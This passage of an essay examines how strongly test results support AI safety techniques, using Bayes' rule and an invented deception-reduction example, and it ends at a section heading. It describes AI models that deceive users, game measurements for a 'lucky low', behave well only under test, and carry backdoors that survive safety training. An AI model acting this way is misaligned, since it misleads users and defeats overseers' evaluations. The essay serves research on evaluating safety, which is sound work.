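# When results fit a safety technique's design: how far they show that the technique works

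## What it means for results to fit a safety technique, and what else could explain them

A safety technique, or technique for short, is any method that developers use to make AI systems safer, such as training meant to remove a bad behaviour or an auditing procedure meant to find one. Developers test the techniques they design, and often the result is a match, meaning the result that the design led them to expect.

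A match between results and a technique's design is some evidence that the technique works. Its strength depends on the rival explanations, which are the other ways the same result could have come about if the technique does not work as claimed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this dependence exact. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have begun to treat published safety tests as their main empirical basis for oversight. Developers also use test results in safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

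In an invented example, a developer has a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. The developer tests it on 500 conversations, in each of which the model works on a task for a user and then reports how the work went. A second model, the grader, compares the report with the log of what happened and marks it deceptive if it misleads the user. The model deceives the user in 20% of the conversations, for example by claiming to have sent a file that it never found. The developer then trains the model with a new method that rewards reports that agree with the log, on the theory that this will remove the model's general tendency to mislead people. On the same test, the number of deceptive reports falls from 100 to 5, or 1% of the conversations.

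### Four claims behind one number

A developer with this result could make four different claims about it, and "our training stops the model deceiving users" does not distinguish between them.

The weakest claim it could make is that the score fell. To support even that claim, both runs need enough conversations, the same settings and the same grader. In the invented case, the evidence for it is nearly complete as soon as the second run ends.

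To claim that the technique caused the fall, the developer needs to know what score the model would have reached without it. Between the two runs, the developer may also have given the model other training or changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the technique. To do that, the developer would need to compare the model with a second one that went through everything except the technique.

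The developer would like to claim more than that, because it designed the technique to remove the model's general tendency to mislead. But the model could also reach 1% by learning to write almost nothing about how its work went. A comparison with an untreated model would give the same result under either explanation, since the technique caused the fall in both. Telling them apart requires looking at how the model behaves and reasons. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) describes four ways to do so for deception: change the incentives to see whether the behaviour changes too, read the model's written reasoning, compare its stated intentions with its later actions, and examine its internal activity.

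The written reasoning is useful here only if training has not shaped it. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the scoring code in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes, the practice rounds whose scores steer the training. The company thought it plausible that this had some effect on the model's capacity for hidden reasoning.

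The claim that the fall will hold in real use is the hardest to support, since users bring situations that no test contains. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the situation matters, using 1,532 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a neutral version and a version that differs only by adding pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive unnoticed or a conflict between goals. On tasks that involve software tools, OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Sol deceived in 2.2% of the neutral versions and 36.8% of the others. If the invented developer's 500 conversations were all neutral, its 1% could be accurate and still poorly predict what happens when a user has a deadline.

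Published results already show a similar gap. Quartz (2026) reports that in Anthropic's internal audit, Claude Opus 5 gave fewer deceptive outputs than any earlier model from the company. Xu and colleagues found the same model deceptive in 9% of neutral tool-use tasks and in 36% when an inducement was added. The two tests define and provoke deception differently, so both findings can be true. A reader could not have worked out Xu and colleagues' figures from the audit alone.

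The fall could last in real use even if the intended mechanism did not cause it. But before release there is no record of real use to check, so understanding the mechanism is among the best grounds for expecting a test result to carry over.

### The rival explanations

Seven rivals cover most of the doubts that researchers raise about a result like this one, and several can be true at once.

- Chance. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its score moves from run to run; *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) measured variation of up to 4.8 percentage points in safety scores. A fall from 100 deceptive reports to 5 is far too large for this. On a test of ten conversations, however, a model whose true rate had stayed at 20% would show no deception about one time in ten.
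- A faulty measure or grader. The training may teach the model to mislead in ways that the grader misses, for instance by leaving a failure out of the report instead of denying it. When *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated safety graders against 6,442 human-verified samples, they proved unreliable.
- A general change in the model's ability. If the trained model is simply better at its tasks, it has fewer failures to hide, and the deception rate drops although its readiness to deceive has not changed. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability.
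- Overfitting to the evaluation. The model improves on the test in a narrow way that does not carry over to comparable situations, which Anthropic calls Goodharting. The invented model might have learned to report honestly about missing files, because the test is full of them, and about nothing else.
- Evaluation awareness. This is a model's recognition that it faces a test, whether or not it mentions the fact. The trained model might report honestly whenever a conversation looks artificial and mislead real users at the old rate.
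- Another cause present at the same time. Some other part of the process may have lowered the score. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a model that went through extra training on its own answers, with no new content at all, and for a while scored as safer on one of two question sets.
- Selective reporting. The developer may have tried a dozen versions of the training and published the one that scored 1%. Models can do the same thing: *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes a model that kept repeating a measurement of unchanged code "to get a lucky low".

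These alternative explanations cast doubt on different claims. If the result comes from chance, a faulty grader or selective reporting, deception may not have fallen at all. If there was another cause, deception did fall, but not because of the technique. With overfitting or evaluation awareness, the technique may have caused the fall, but only on the test, so a comparison with an untreated model does not rule out either explanation.

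Chance is the easiest explanation to deal with, since researchers can run the test again. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single run per prompt puts 7.6% of prompts in the wrong category, and recommends at least three runs. Yet according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of the 445 benchmark articles in one large review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

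Separating honesty from ability is harder. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this by asking each model the same factual question twice, once neutrally and once in a situation that rewards a false answer. They treated the neutral answer as the model's belief, and counted an answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computing power used in training, while honesty tended to fall. A test that treated correct answers as honest ones would therefore have wrongly rated the larger models as more honest. The MASK score does not count an evasive answer as a lie. That definition is reasonable, but it matters for the invented case because a technique could improve the score by teaching a model to dodge questions.

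The usual protection against overfitting is a held-out test, one that played no part in building, tuning or choosing the technique. Ren and colleagues keep 500 of their 1,500 examples private for this purpose. Anthropic describes a stricter procedure. When its audits or monitoring find a problem, staff build a small separate test that recreates it, try remedies on that test, and draw the training data from a third source, so that the audits themselves stay held out. Anthropic acknowledges that audit findings still influence training indirectly, but it judges the resulting risk of overfitting to be low for Claude Mythos Preview.

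A private set of questions may also be too easy a test if it is written in the same style as the public ones. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested five models on 370 requests, each worded in several ways that kept the same meaning. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the standard wording but an unsafe one in some other wording.

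*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the measurable sensitivity of a model's outputs to cues that it is being tested, and warns against reading consciousness into the term. How often a model mentions unprompted that it is being tested is a weak guide to whether it can recognize tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites findings by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on two successive Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, the newer model identified tests in 45.5% of cases, up from 12.5% for its predecessor, but the rate at which it mentioned them unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

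The starting figure can be doubted for the same reason as the final one. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* proposes, as a plausible alternative to the usual reading, that models sometimes misbehave in tests as a performance for researchers who seem to be looking for misbehaviour. If that happened here, the invented model's original 20% overstated how often it deceived real users, and the training may have removed little more than the performance. The paper does not claim to rule out the usual, more worrying reading.

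### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Most of these rival explanations can undermine any claim about an AI system, but they weaken safety claims more because a safety claim asserts that something is absent. A developer might say, for example, that its model will not deceive users. By contrast, one correct proof is enough to show that a model can prove a certain theorem. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, contrasts what a system can do with what nobody can make it do, even deliberately.

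Clean results can still be useful evidence, but Kaur shows that their value depends on how common the harm is. Take a serious kind of deception, such as hiding the deletion of a customer's records. A model that did this in one conversation in a hundred would get through 299 test conversations without a slip less than 5% of the time, so a clean run is good evidence against a rate that high. A model that did it in one conversation in a thousand would get through even 520 without a slip about six times in ten, so a clean run is very weak evidence against that rate. For the rarest harms, Kaur concludes that no passive test of this kind and of feasible size is enough. The calculation also assumes that the trials are roughly independent and resemble real use, and both assumptions make most tests look more informative than they are.

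Failures are a different kind of evidence, because one reproduced deception shows that the model can still deceive. It doesn't show how often, a limit that *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) points out for adversarial tests. Developers do react to such cases. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In its August 2026 risk report, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

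Averages also hide how serious the failures are. Navaie argues that a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. In the invented example, somebody should therefore read the five remaining deceptive reports. The technique looks better than its score if they concern trivial slips, but much worse if they come from the five conversations in which the user had most to lose. In that case, the 95% reduction is almost irrelevant.

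An AI model may behave differently because it is being tested, unlike bridges and most other systems in safety engineering. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that schemes in 5% of test cases, under a limit of 10%. If test-like conditions suppress the behaviour by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, and the developer has certified a model that breaks the limit. More runs of the same test would not help. The paper proves that an average over test-like and ordinary situations cannot reveal the difference, because a model that behaves perfectly in every test and badly everywhere else can have the same average as one that behaves moderately well throughout.

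Outside reviewers raised a related objection to a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme against its overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) sets out several counter-cases, which are arguments the reviewers built to attack the original. In one, they argue that the developer had not shown that the model was trying its hardest on the tests, and that behaviour on particular tasks cannot by itself establish that a dangerous ability is absent. This objection is strong when a serious decision depends on the results, but weaker against a modest claim such as "deception on this test fell by 19 points".

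When an audit of a real model finds no flaws, researchers can't tell whether the model has none or the audit missed them. They therefore test auditing techniques on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw, such as a hidden objective. If an audit of a model organism finds nothing, researchers know that the audit has failed.

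## How much a match should raise confidence: priors, likelihoods and rival explanations

With an ordinary model, nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so an evaluator who sees a match has to divide belief among several explanations. Bayes' rule determines how much the match should shift belief in each one.

The rule needs two kinds of input. The prior of a hypothesis is the probability that the evaluator gives it before seeing the result. Its likelihood is how probable the result would be if the hypothesis were true. For two hypotheses A and B and a result E, the odds form of the rule is:

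P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

P(A | E) means the probability of A given E. The evaluator multiplies the old odds by the last fraction, the likelihood ratio, to get the new odds. If both hypotheses make the result equally probable, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change, however striking the result looks.

For a list of hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ, exactly one of which is true, the rule becomes:

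P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) / [P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) × P(E | Hₙ)]

The sum at the bottom is the overall probability of the result, which the evaluator gets by averaging over all the explanations.

### The invented example in numbers

The invented developer's training cut deceptive reports from 20% to 1% of test conversations. Count any score of 1% or lower as a pass, and suppose that an evaluator considers three hypotheses:

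- Works: the training removed the model's general tendency to mislead users.
- Good only on tests: through overfitting or evaluation awareness, the training improved behaviour on this test and others like it, but not in real use.
- No effect: the technique changed nothing, and the score fell because of a faulty grader, some other training or selective reporting.

The evaluator gives a prior of 0.3 that the technique works, 0.2 that it is good only on tests and 0.5 that it has no effect, and puts the chances of a pass at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05 respectively. All six figures are illustrative. Among 1,000 techniques in these proportions, 285 of the 300 that work would pass, along with 180 of the 200 that are good only on tests and 25 of the 500 with no effect. Of these 490 passes, 285, or 58%, would come from techniques that work.

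Now suppose the evaluator adds a more realistic test, built from real users' logs, including their deadlines and lost files. A model that behaves well only on tests would often not recognise it as a test, so its chance of passing is 0.3.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of passing the original test | Probability after that pass | Chance of passing the realistic test | Probability after both passes |
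|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Good only on tests | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| No effect | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | under 0.01 |

The original test nearly rules out "no effect", because a pass is 19 times as probable if the technique works than if it has no effect. The test barely separates "works" from "good only on tests", where the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Both hypotheses therefore gain at the expense of "no effect". A developer can correctly report that confidence in the technique has nearly doubled, from 0.30 to 0.58, but the probability of the main worry, that the technique is good only on tests, has nearly doubled too.

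On the realistic test, the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is 3. This is higher than on the original test because a model that has only learned to do well on tests is much less likely to pass the realistic one. A working technique is also less likely to pass it, but only slightly.

### When the evaluators disagree

Critics of Bayesian reasoning usually object to its priors, since two competent people can start from different ones. Evidence can eventually bring them to agree, as defenders often reply, but only if it distinguishes between the hypotheses they disagree about.

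Suppose an optimist starts with 0.6 for "works", 0.1 for "good only on tests" and 0.3 for "no effect", while a sceptic starts with 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5. They agree on how likely the technique is to pass under each hypothesis. After it passes the original test, both think "no effect" is very unlikely, at 2% for the optimist and 5% for the sceptic. But the optimist gives "works" 0.84 and the sceptic gives it 0.10, so their gap on "works" has grown from 55 percentage points to 74, though neither has made a mistake. They disagreed mainly about whether good behaviour would carry over beyond tests, and the original test gave almost no evidence about that.

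After the realistic test, the optimist's confidence is 0.95 and the sceptic's is 0.26. Three more tests as good as the realistic one, with no shared weaknesses, would raise the sceptic's confidence to about 0.9. Reaching 0.9 with tests like the original would take more than eighty passes, even if we generously assume that the passes are independent.

Even evaluators who agree on the prior for "works" can disagree after seeing the same result. A third evaluator might also start with 0.3 for "works" but give "good only on tests" 0.5 and "no effect" 0.2. After the original test, this evaluator would reach only 0.38, against 0.58 in the table, solely because the two divided the other 0.7 differently among the rivals. A developer who publishes only the prior for "works" therefore leaves out the priors for the rivals, which readers need.

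A match should also barely change confidence when every explanation makes it likely. Suppose the developer's test asks only about trivial tasks on which even the untreated model rarely misleads, so that the chances of passing under the three explanations are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95. With the original priors, a pass raises "works" from 0.30 to 0.307. Bayes' rule never multiplies a hypothesis's probability by more than 1 divided by the overall probability of the result. Here the overall probability of a pass was 0.968, so no explanation's probability could have risen by more than about 3% of its starting value.

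Failing the same easy test would have lowered the probability that the technique works to 0.09. An evaluator's probabilities after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average to the prior. So if passing a test raises confidence only a little, either failing it lowers confidence only a little or failure is very unlikely. It makes sense to run easy tests to catch disasters, but it makes no sense to count fifty passes on them as fifty pieces of support. Philosophers call a test severe only if the claim would probably have failed it had the claim been false.

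### Explanations nobody has listed

The sum in Bayes' rule requires a complete list of explanations, and the three above are not a complete list. Philosophers of science use the term "catch-all" for the hypothesis that the true explanation is one nobody has listed. An evaluator can reserve some prior probability for the catch-all but can't determine its likelihood, because nobody can say how probable a 1% deception rate would be under an explanation that nobody has described.

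The evaluator can try every value for the probability of a pass under the catch-all. If the catch-all gets a prior of 0.1 and the other priors shrink in proportion, the probability of "works" after the original test lies between 0.47, if the catch-all makes a pass certain, and 0.58, if it makes a pass impossible. After both tests the range is 0.61 to 0.82, so the unlisted explanation makes more difference after two good tests than after one. If it makes both passes certain, its own probability rises from 0.10 to 0.26, because the tests have made the listed rival explanations less probable.

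Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), proposed that scientists avoid the problem by comparing only the theories they have. The odds form leaves out the catch-all, so after the original test "works" is about 1.6 times as probable as "good only on tests", however probable other explanations are. This is a good rule for choosing between two explanations, but it is less help to someone deciding whether to release a model, who needs to know how probable it is that the technique works.

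John Earman kept the catch-all in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) and examined what happens when someone thinks of a new theory. The new theory would naturally be given a share of the catch-all's probability. But if each new theory takes a share of what is left, later ones start with so little that evidence can hardly make them credible. At some point people have to set their priors afresh, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how. The same problem arises in AI evaluation. An evaluator who drew up the three hypotheses above could easily have missed the possibility that the invented model's initial 20% was partly an act put on for researchers, in which case the model would probably pass both tests.

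P. Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) gives a historical reason for the evaluator to reserve a generous share of probability for explanations nobody has thought of. He argues that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of while failing to conceive of others that fitted their evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted. Much of his evidence comes from nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Darwin's. Ruling out every known rival is a sound way to find the true explanation only if it is among those being considered.

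Stanford's historical cases involve fundamental theories about things that scientists could not observe. These cases give less reason to doubt a much more modest claim, such as "This training reduced deception on these tasks." The claim "This training removed the general tendency to deceive" is closer to his cases, because it concerns a hidden cause in a field with few settled theories.

*The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), by Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger, gives a partial answer. It proves that, on fairly weak assumptions, failing to find alternatives to a theory after a serious search is evidence for the theory, because such failures are more likely when few alternatives exist. The proof does not show how strong this evidence is. Searchers may also find nothing because the problem is hard, in which case their failure is weak evidence about how many alternatives exist.

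How much a failed search for other explanations should lower the probability that one exists depends on how likely the search was to find it. As a simplified example, suppose the evaluator gives an unlisted explanation a probability of 0.10 and then asks outsiders to look for one. If they would find it half the time when it exists, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 0.05. If they would find it one time in ten, finding nothing lowers it only to about 0.09. So "we could think of no other explanation" is nearly worthless as evidence from a team that spent an afternoon looking, even more so if the team designed the technique.

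*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* offers some evidence that outside reviewers can find gaps in a safety argument. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's safety case, which argued that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. The reviewers responded with two accidents that involved no concealment. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital led to 45 minutes of erroneous orders and a loss of more than $460 million. These accidents show that the safety case had left out a route to severe harm that tests of stealth could not have ruled out, though they do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in question, was dangerous.

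### Whether behaviour can favour an aligned rule at all

A more radical objection is that no amount of good behaviour can count as evidence that a model is safe. Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, compares two rules that a language model might have learned: to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both rules fit all the same data up to that moment. That date has now passed, but the same argument can be made with a later one.

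The article summarises *'Interpretability' and 'Alignment' Are Fool's Errands* (2025), a paper in *AI & Society* by Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa. Arvan adapts Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", which concerns predicates that match ordinary ones until some future time and then diverge. Arvan argues that for every aligned rule that observations seem to confirm, infinitely many misaligned, time-limited rules fit equally well, and concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, however much evidence researchers collect.

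Part of this is correct. If two rules make everything observed so far equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 1, so by the odds form of Bayes' rule the observations cannot favour either. But the conclusion about probability also depends on the priors, which cannot be found by counting rules. Infinitely many rules can have a small total probability. For example, an evaluator could give the rule that switches in the first year a prior of 0.1, the next one 0.05, the next 0.025 and so on, halving each time, and all the switching rules together would have a probability of 0.2.

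With priors like these, honest behaviour does count against the switching rules as a group, because each year without a switch refutes one of them. After three years, the probability of the rule that never switches rises from 0.80 to 0.97, although its odds against each surviving switching rule are unchanged. The argument fails if the switch depends on an event such as gaining power, because years without that event refute none of the switching rules.

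Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, use a parody to attack the step from "more rules" to "more probable". They are responding to a different argument that takes the same step, namely that training should usually produce schemers because more goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty. Their example is a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of functions that fit all the examples has hundreds of millions of digits, and virtually all of these functions give wrong answers on other sums. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new sums, yet networks trained this way do generalise.

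Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately built networks that fitted the training examples almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. These networks lay close to the ones that ordinary training finds, but ordinary training avoided them and reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples in the case shown. Training evidently favours some functions heavily over others, so an evaluator has no reason to treat all the functions that fit the training examples as equally likely.

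This seems to defeat the claim that misalignment is overwhelmingly probable by count alone, but it doesn't show that the prior for "good only on tests" is low. Machine-learning researchers have often checked whether models generalise to new sums and new images, but nobody has checked how a model behaves once it has real power over people. There is also evidence that models can learn conditional rules. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers planted a "backdoor", a bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, and standard safety training failed to remove it. Because the researchers planted the rule, the experiment shows that such a rule can survive safety training, but not that one is likely to arise unprompted. An evaluator should give a rival explanation with a known mechanism, such as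 evaluation awareness, a far higher prior than a rule made up to fit the data.

The other reply is to choose better tests. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a conditional version of the underdetermination claim. The proof assumes that evaluators see a model in only finitely many situations and that the model's behaviour can depend on cues that it is in a test. Under these conditions, no such behavioural test can distinguish two hypotheses about the model that agree in every tested situation but differ elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro accepts that behavioural tests remain informative.

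A toy example in the same paper illustrates the remedy. A simulated agent has to cross a bridge over lava. Blue guardrails mark the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in use they appear only half the time. Three kinds of agent would do well on the test: a robust one, one that needs the guardrails to find its way, and one that takes dangerous shortcuts whenever it sees few guardrails. An evaluator could distinguish the robust agent from the other two by removing the guardrails from some test layouts. The theorem would still apply to the new test, but with a different and smaller set of rivals.

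Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in real use can differ. If the two are equally likely, the probability of any given action can differ between them by at most √(2I), where I is the information, in units called nats, that the model's inputs carry about which one it is in. I is zero if the inputs reveal nothing and about 0.69 if they show with certainty which it is. When I is 0.02, the limit is 20 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of at most one point, an evaluator would have to reduce I to 0.00005, so the bound gives little assurance about rare but serious acts.

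Some cues are also impossible to hide. A laboratory can make a simulated power grid look convincing, but it cannot give a model control of the real grid as a test. Arvan's argument is strongest here. For that situation, the evaluator has to rely on knowledge of how the technique works or avoid giving the model such power.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reviews mathematical results, including one by Agarwal that finite observations cannot generally certify an alignment property over an unlimited range of inputs. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results, which do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. Certifying a property also requires ruling out every exception, whereas evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 can help someone decide what to do next.

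### Support is different from confidence

Evaluators often confuse how probable a claim is now with how much a result added to that probability. A claim can be very probable after a test that contributed nothing, because everyone already believed it. A result can also support a claim strongly and still leave it improbable. For example, if a claim starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a result is 100 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, the claim's probability rises to only about 9%.

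I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, measured the addition by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and called it the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the weights of independent tests simply add up. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed a different scale in *Degree of Factual Support* (1952):

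support = [P(E | H) − P(E | not H)] / [P(E | H) + P(E | not H)]

This measure runs from −1, when the result refutes the hypothesis, through 0, when the result is irrelevant, to 1, when the result could have happened only if the hypothesis were true. The two measures always rank pieces of evidence in the same order because both depend only on the likelihood ratio.

For the invented developer's original test, the Kemeny–Oppenheim support for "works" is 0.90 if the only rival is "no effect", 0.03 if the only rival is "good only on tests", and 0.53 against both together. A press release could truthfully quote any of these numbers, so readers need to know which rivals it was calculated against.

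Measures of support avoid arguments about priors when they compare H with one definite rival, but not when they compare it with "not H". "Not H" is a mixture of rivals, and the probability of a pass under the mixture depends on how much weight each one gets. For the evaluator who thought "good only on tests" more likely, the support for "works" falls from 0.53 to 0.18. The catch-all is also part of the mixture, so the calculation has to include it too.

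### Adding up a safety case

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby use measures like these in Assurance 2.0, their method for building and reviewing safety cases. They ask reviewers to judge evidence both by how probable it makes a claim and by how well it distinguishes the claim from its negation. They also separate a claim about what somebody measured from the more useful claim that the measurement is meant to support. In the invented case, the first is "the grader marked 1% of reports as deceptive" and the second is "the model rarely deceives users". Good logs could make the first almost certain and still leave the second in serious doubt.

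Besides considering evidence, reviewers of assurance cases look for "defeaters", or specific reasons to doubt the argument, and try to resolve them (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*). Any that remain are recorded as residual doubts that somebody has to accept.

Two of the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case tried the confirmation measures. For each claim, they asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that the exercise was valuable because it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". They recommend it if time permits.

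That lukewarm verdict matches wider experience. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on safety cases and similar documents in industry. Most preferred qualitative methods, such as peer review, checklists and searching for defeaters, and had concerns about numerical ones. Diemert and colleagues also report that Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce published worked examples of numerical methods, but had little success or got implausible results. So the formulas are best used to find the weak step in an argument, and a final figure such as "94% confidence" deserves much less trust.

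Even with trustworthy figures, a whole safety case would be hard to support. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a fragment of an argument that an AI system could not give serious help to cyberattackers. The fragment had only seven components, but all of them had to hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component.

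If a safety case has seven independent components, the evaluator multiplies their probabilities, so 99.3% confidence in each gives about 95% confidence in the conclusion. With only 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be 70%. With 82%, the invented technique's probability after two tests, it would be 25%. A safety case with 70 independent components would need more than 99.9% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

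Barrett and colleagues warn that their result applies to this structure, in which the conclusion needs every component and the components are independent. Dependence between the components could lower confidence in the conclusion only slightly, however. They also tried adding the doubts instead of multiplying the probabilities, which gives the worst case for any pattern of dependence. Seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%, almost the same answer as multiplying gives. If the same mistake would break several components at once, confidence in the conclusion is higher than the product suggests.

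A developer can ease the problem by offering several separate arguments for the same claim, or by claiming less. It is much harder to show that a system poses no cyber risk than to show that the probability of a loss above a given size is below a given limit. The team also proposed using several language models instead of a panel of human experts to estimate the probabilities, which would make the figures easier to reproduce. But models with similar training may well make the same errors, so their agreement could make an estimate look more reliable than it is.

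### When tests or techniques fail together

The calculation that raised the probability that the invented technique works from 0.58 to 0.82 assumed that a model that is good only on tests had a 0.3 chance of passing the realistic test. That figure should be the model's chance of passing given that it has already passed the original test. If both tests contain the same giveaway, such as an odd phrase in the system prompt, that chance might be 0.9, and the probability that the technique works would rise only to 0.61. If the tests also share a faulty grader, so that even a technique with no effect would probably pass again, the second match adds almost nothing and the probability stays at 0.58.

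Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann studied the general problem in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), using a simple model of instruments that may or may not be reliable. In the invented case, the instrument is a grader. A reliable grader passes a model only if the model is sound. An unreliable one passes a model at random, say three times in ten, whether or not it is sound. If each grader has a 0.6 chance of being reliable, passes from two separate graders are 36 times as probable for a sound model as for an unsound one. For two passes from a single grader, the ratio is about 18, so passes from separate graders are stronger evidence, as most people would expect.

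Surprisingly, they found that using one grader twice can give stronger evidence than using two separate graders. If each grader has only a 0.2 chance of being reliable, two separate graders give a ratio of 3.4 and one grader used twice gives 3.8. An unreliable grader would seldom pass a model twice by luck, so the repeated pass is evidence that the grader is reliable.

AI evaluators should be slow to rely on the reversal, because it assumes that an unreliable grader errs at random each time. An automated grader that overlooks omissions will probably overlook them again. If an unreliable grader always passes a model it has passed once, the repeated pass adds no evidence, and the ratio stays at 6 or 1.8, as it was after the first pass.

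Developers face the same question when they stack several techniques so that each can catch what the others miss. Dung and Mai give the two extremes for ten techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and 0.1 if they always coincide. Between these extremes, a 2% chance of a condition that defeats all ten makes the chance of total failure at least 2%, however well the techniques otherwise complement one another.

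The paper compares seven techniques on seven conditions under which they might fail, to see how much their weaknesses might overlap. Training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one all fit easily into current practice, and they have nearly the same weaknesses. All three could fail if a model learns early to feign good behaviour during training, and all three depend on answers being easier to evaluate than to produce. Only one of the seven techniques, a proposed AI that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, avoids the danger that good behaviour in training will not carry over to new situations.

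Dung and Mai based these classifications on argument, not experiment, and they call the analysis exploratory. They are inconsistent about iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs. In the table they mark it as not prone to deceptive behaviour or collusion between AIs, but in the accompanying text they write that it may be prone to both. The similarity among the three common methods seems more secure, because all three use feedback to adjust a model that already has most of its abilities.

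If developers tested each of those three methods and got a match every time, one rival explanation could account for all three matches, namely that the trained models behave well only in situations that resemble their training. The later matches would then add little evidence against that explanation. Results from a technique with different weaknesses, or from situations very different from the training, would be stronger evidence.

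## Whether it matters how the match was obtained: prediction, severe tests and selection

The calculations so far used only the result and how probable each explanation made it, not how the developer obtained it. The invented developer might have designed its training method, run the test once and seen deceptive reports fall to 1%. Or it might have adjusted the method for months, checking each version on the same 500 conversations, until the score reached 1%. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether the 1% score is equally good evidence in both cases.

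Philosophers call a fit between a hypothesis and some data an accommodation if the hypothesis was designed to fit the data, and a prediction if it wasn't. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that on this definition a hypothesis can predict data that were already known. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein explained it with general relativity. Many philosophers still count the fit as a prediction, because he seems not to have used the oddity to build the theory.

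A developer who adjusts a training method changes the model itself, unlike an astronomer who adjusts a theory to fit the planets. If the model trained with the last version scores 1%, it really does mislead the user in about 1% of those test conversations, grader errors aside. The doubt about accommodation therefore concerns the larger claim that the method removed a general tendency to mislead.

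### Prediction and accommodation

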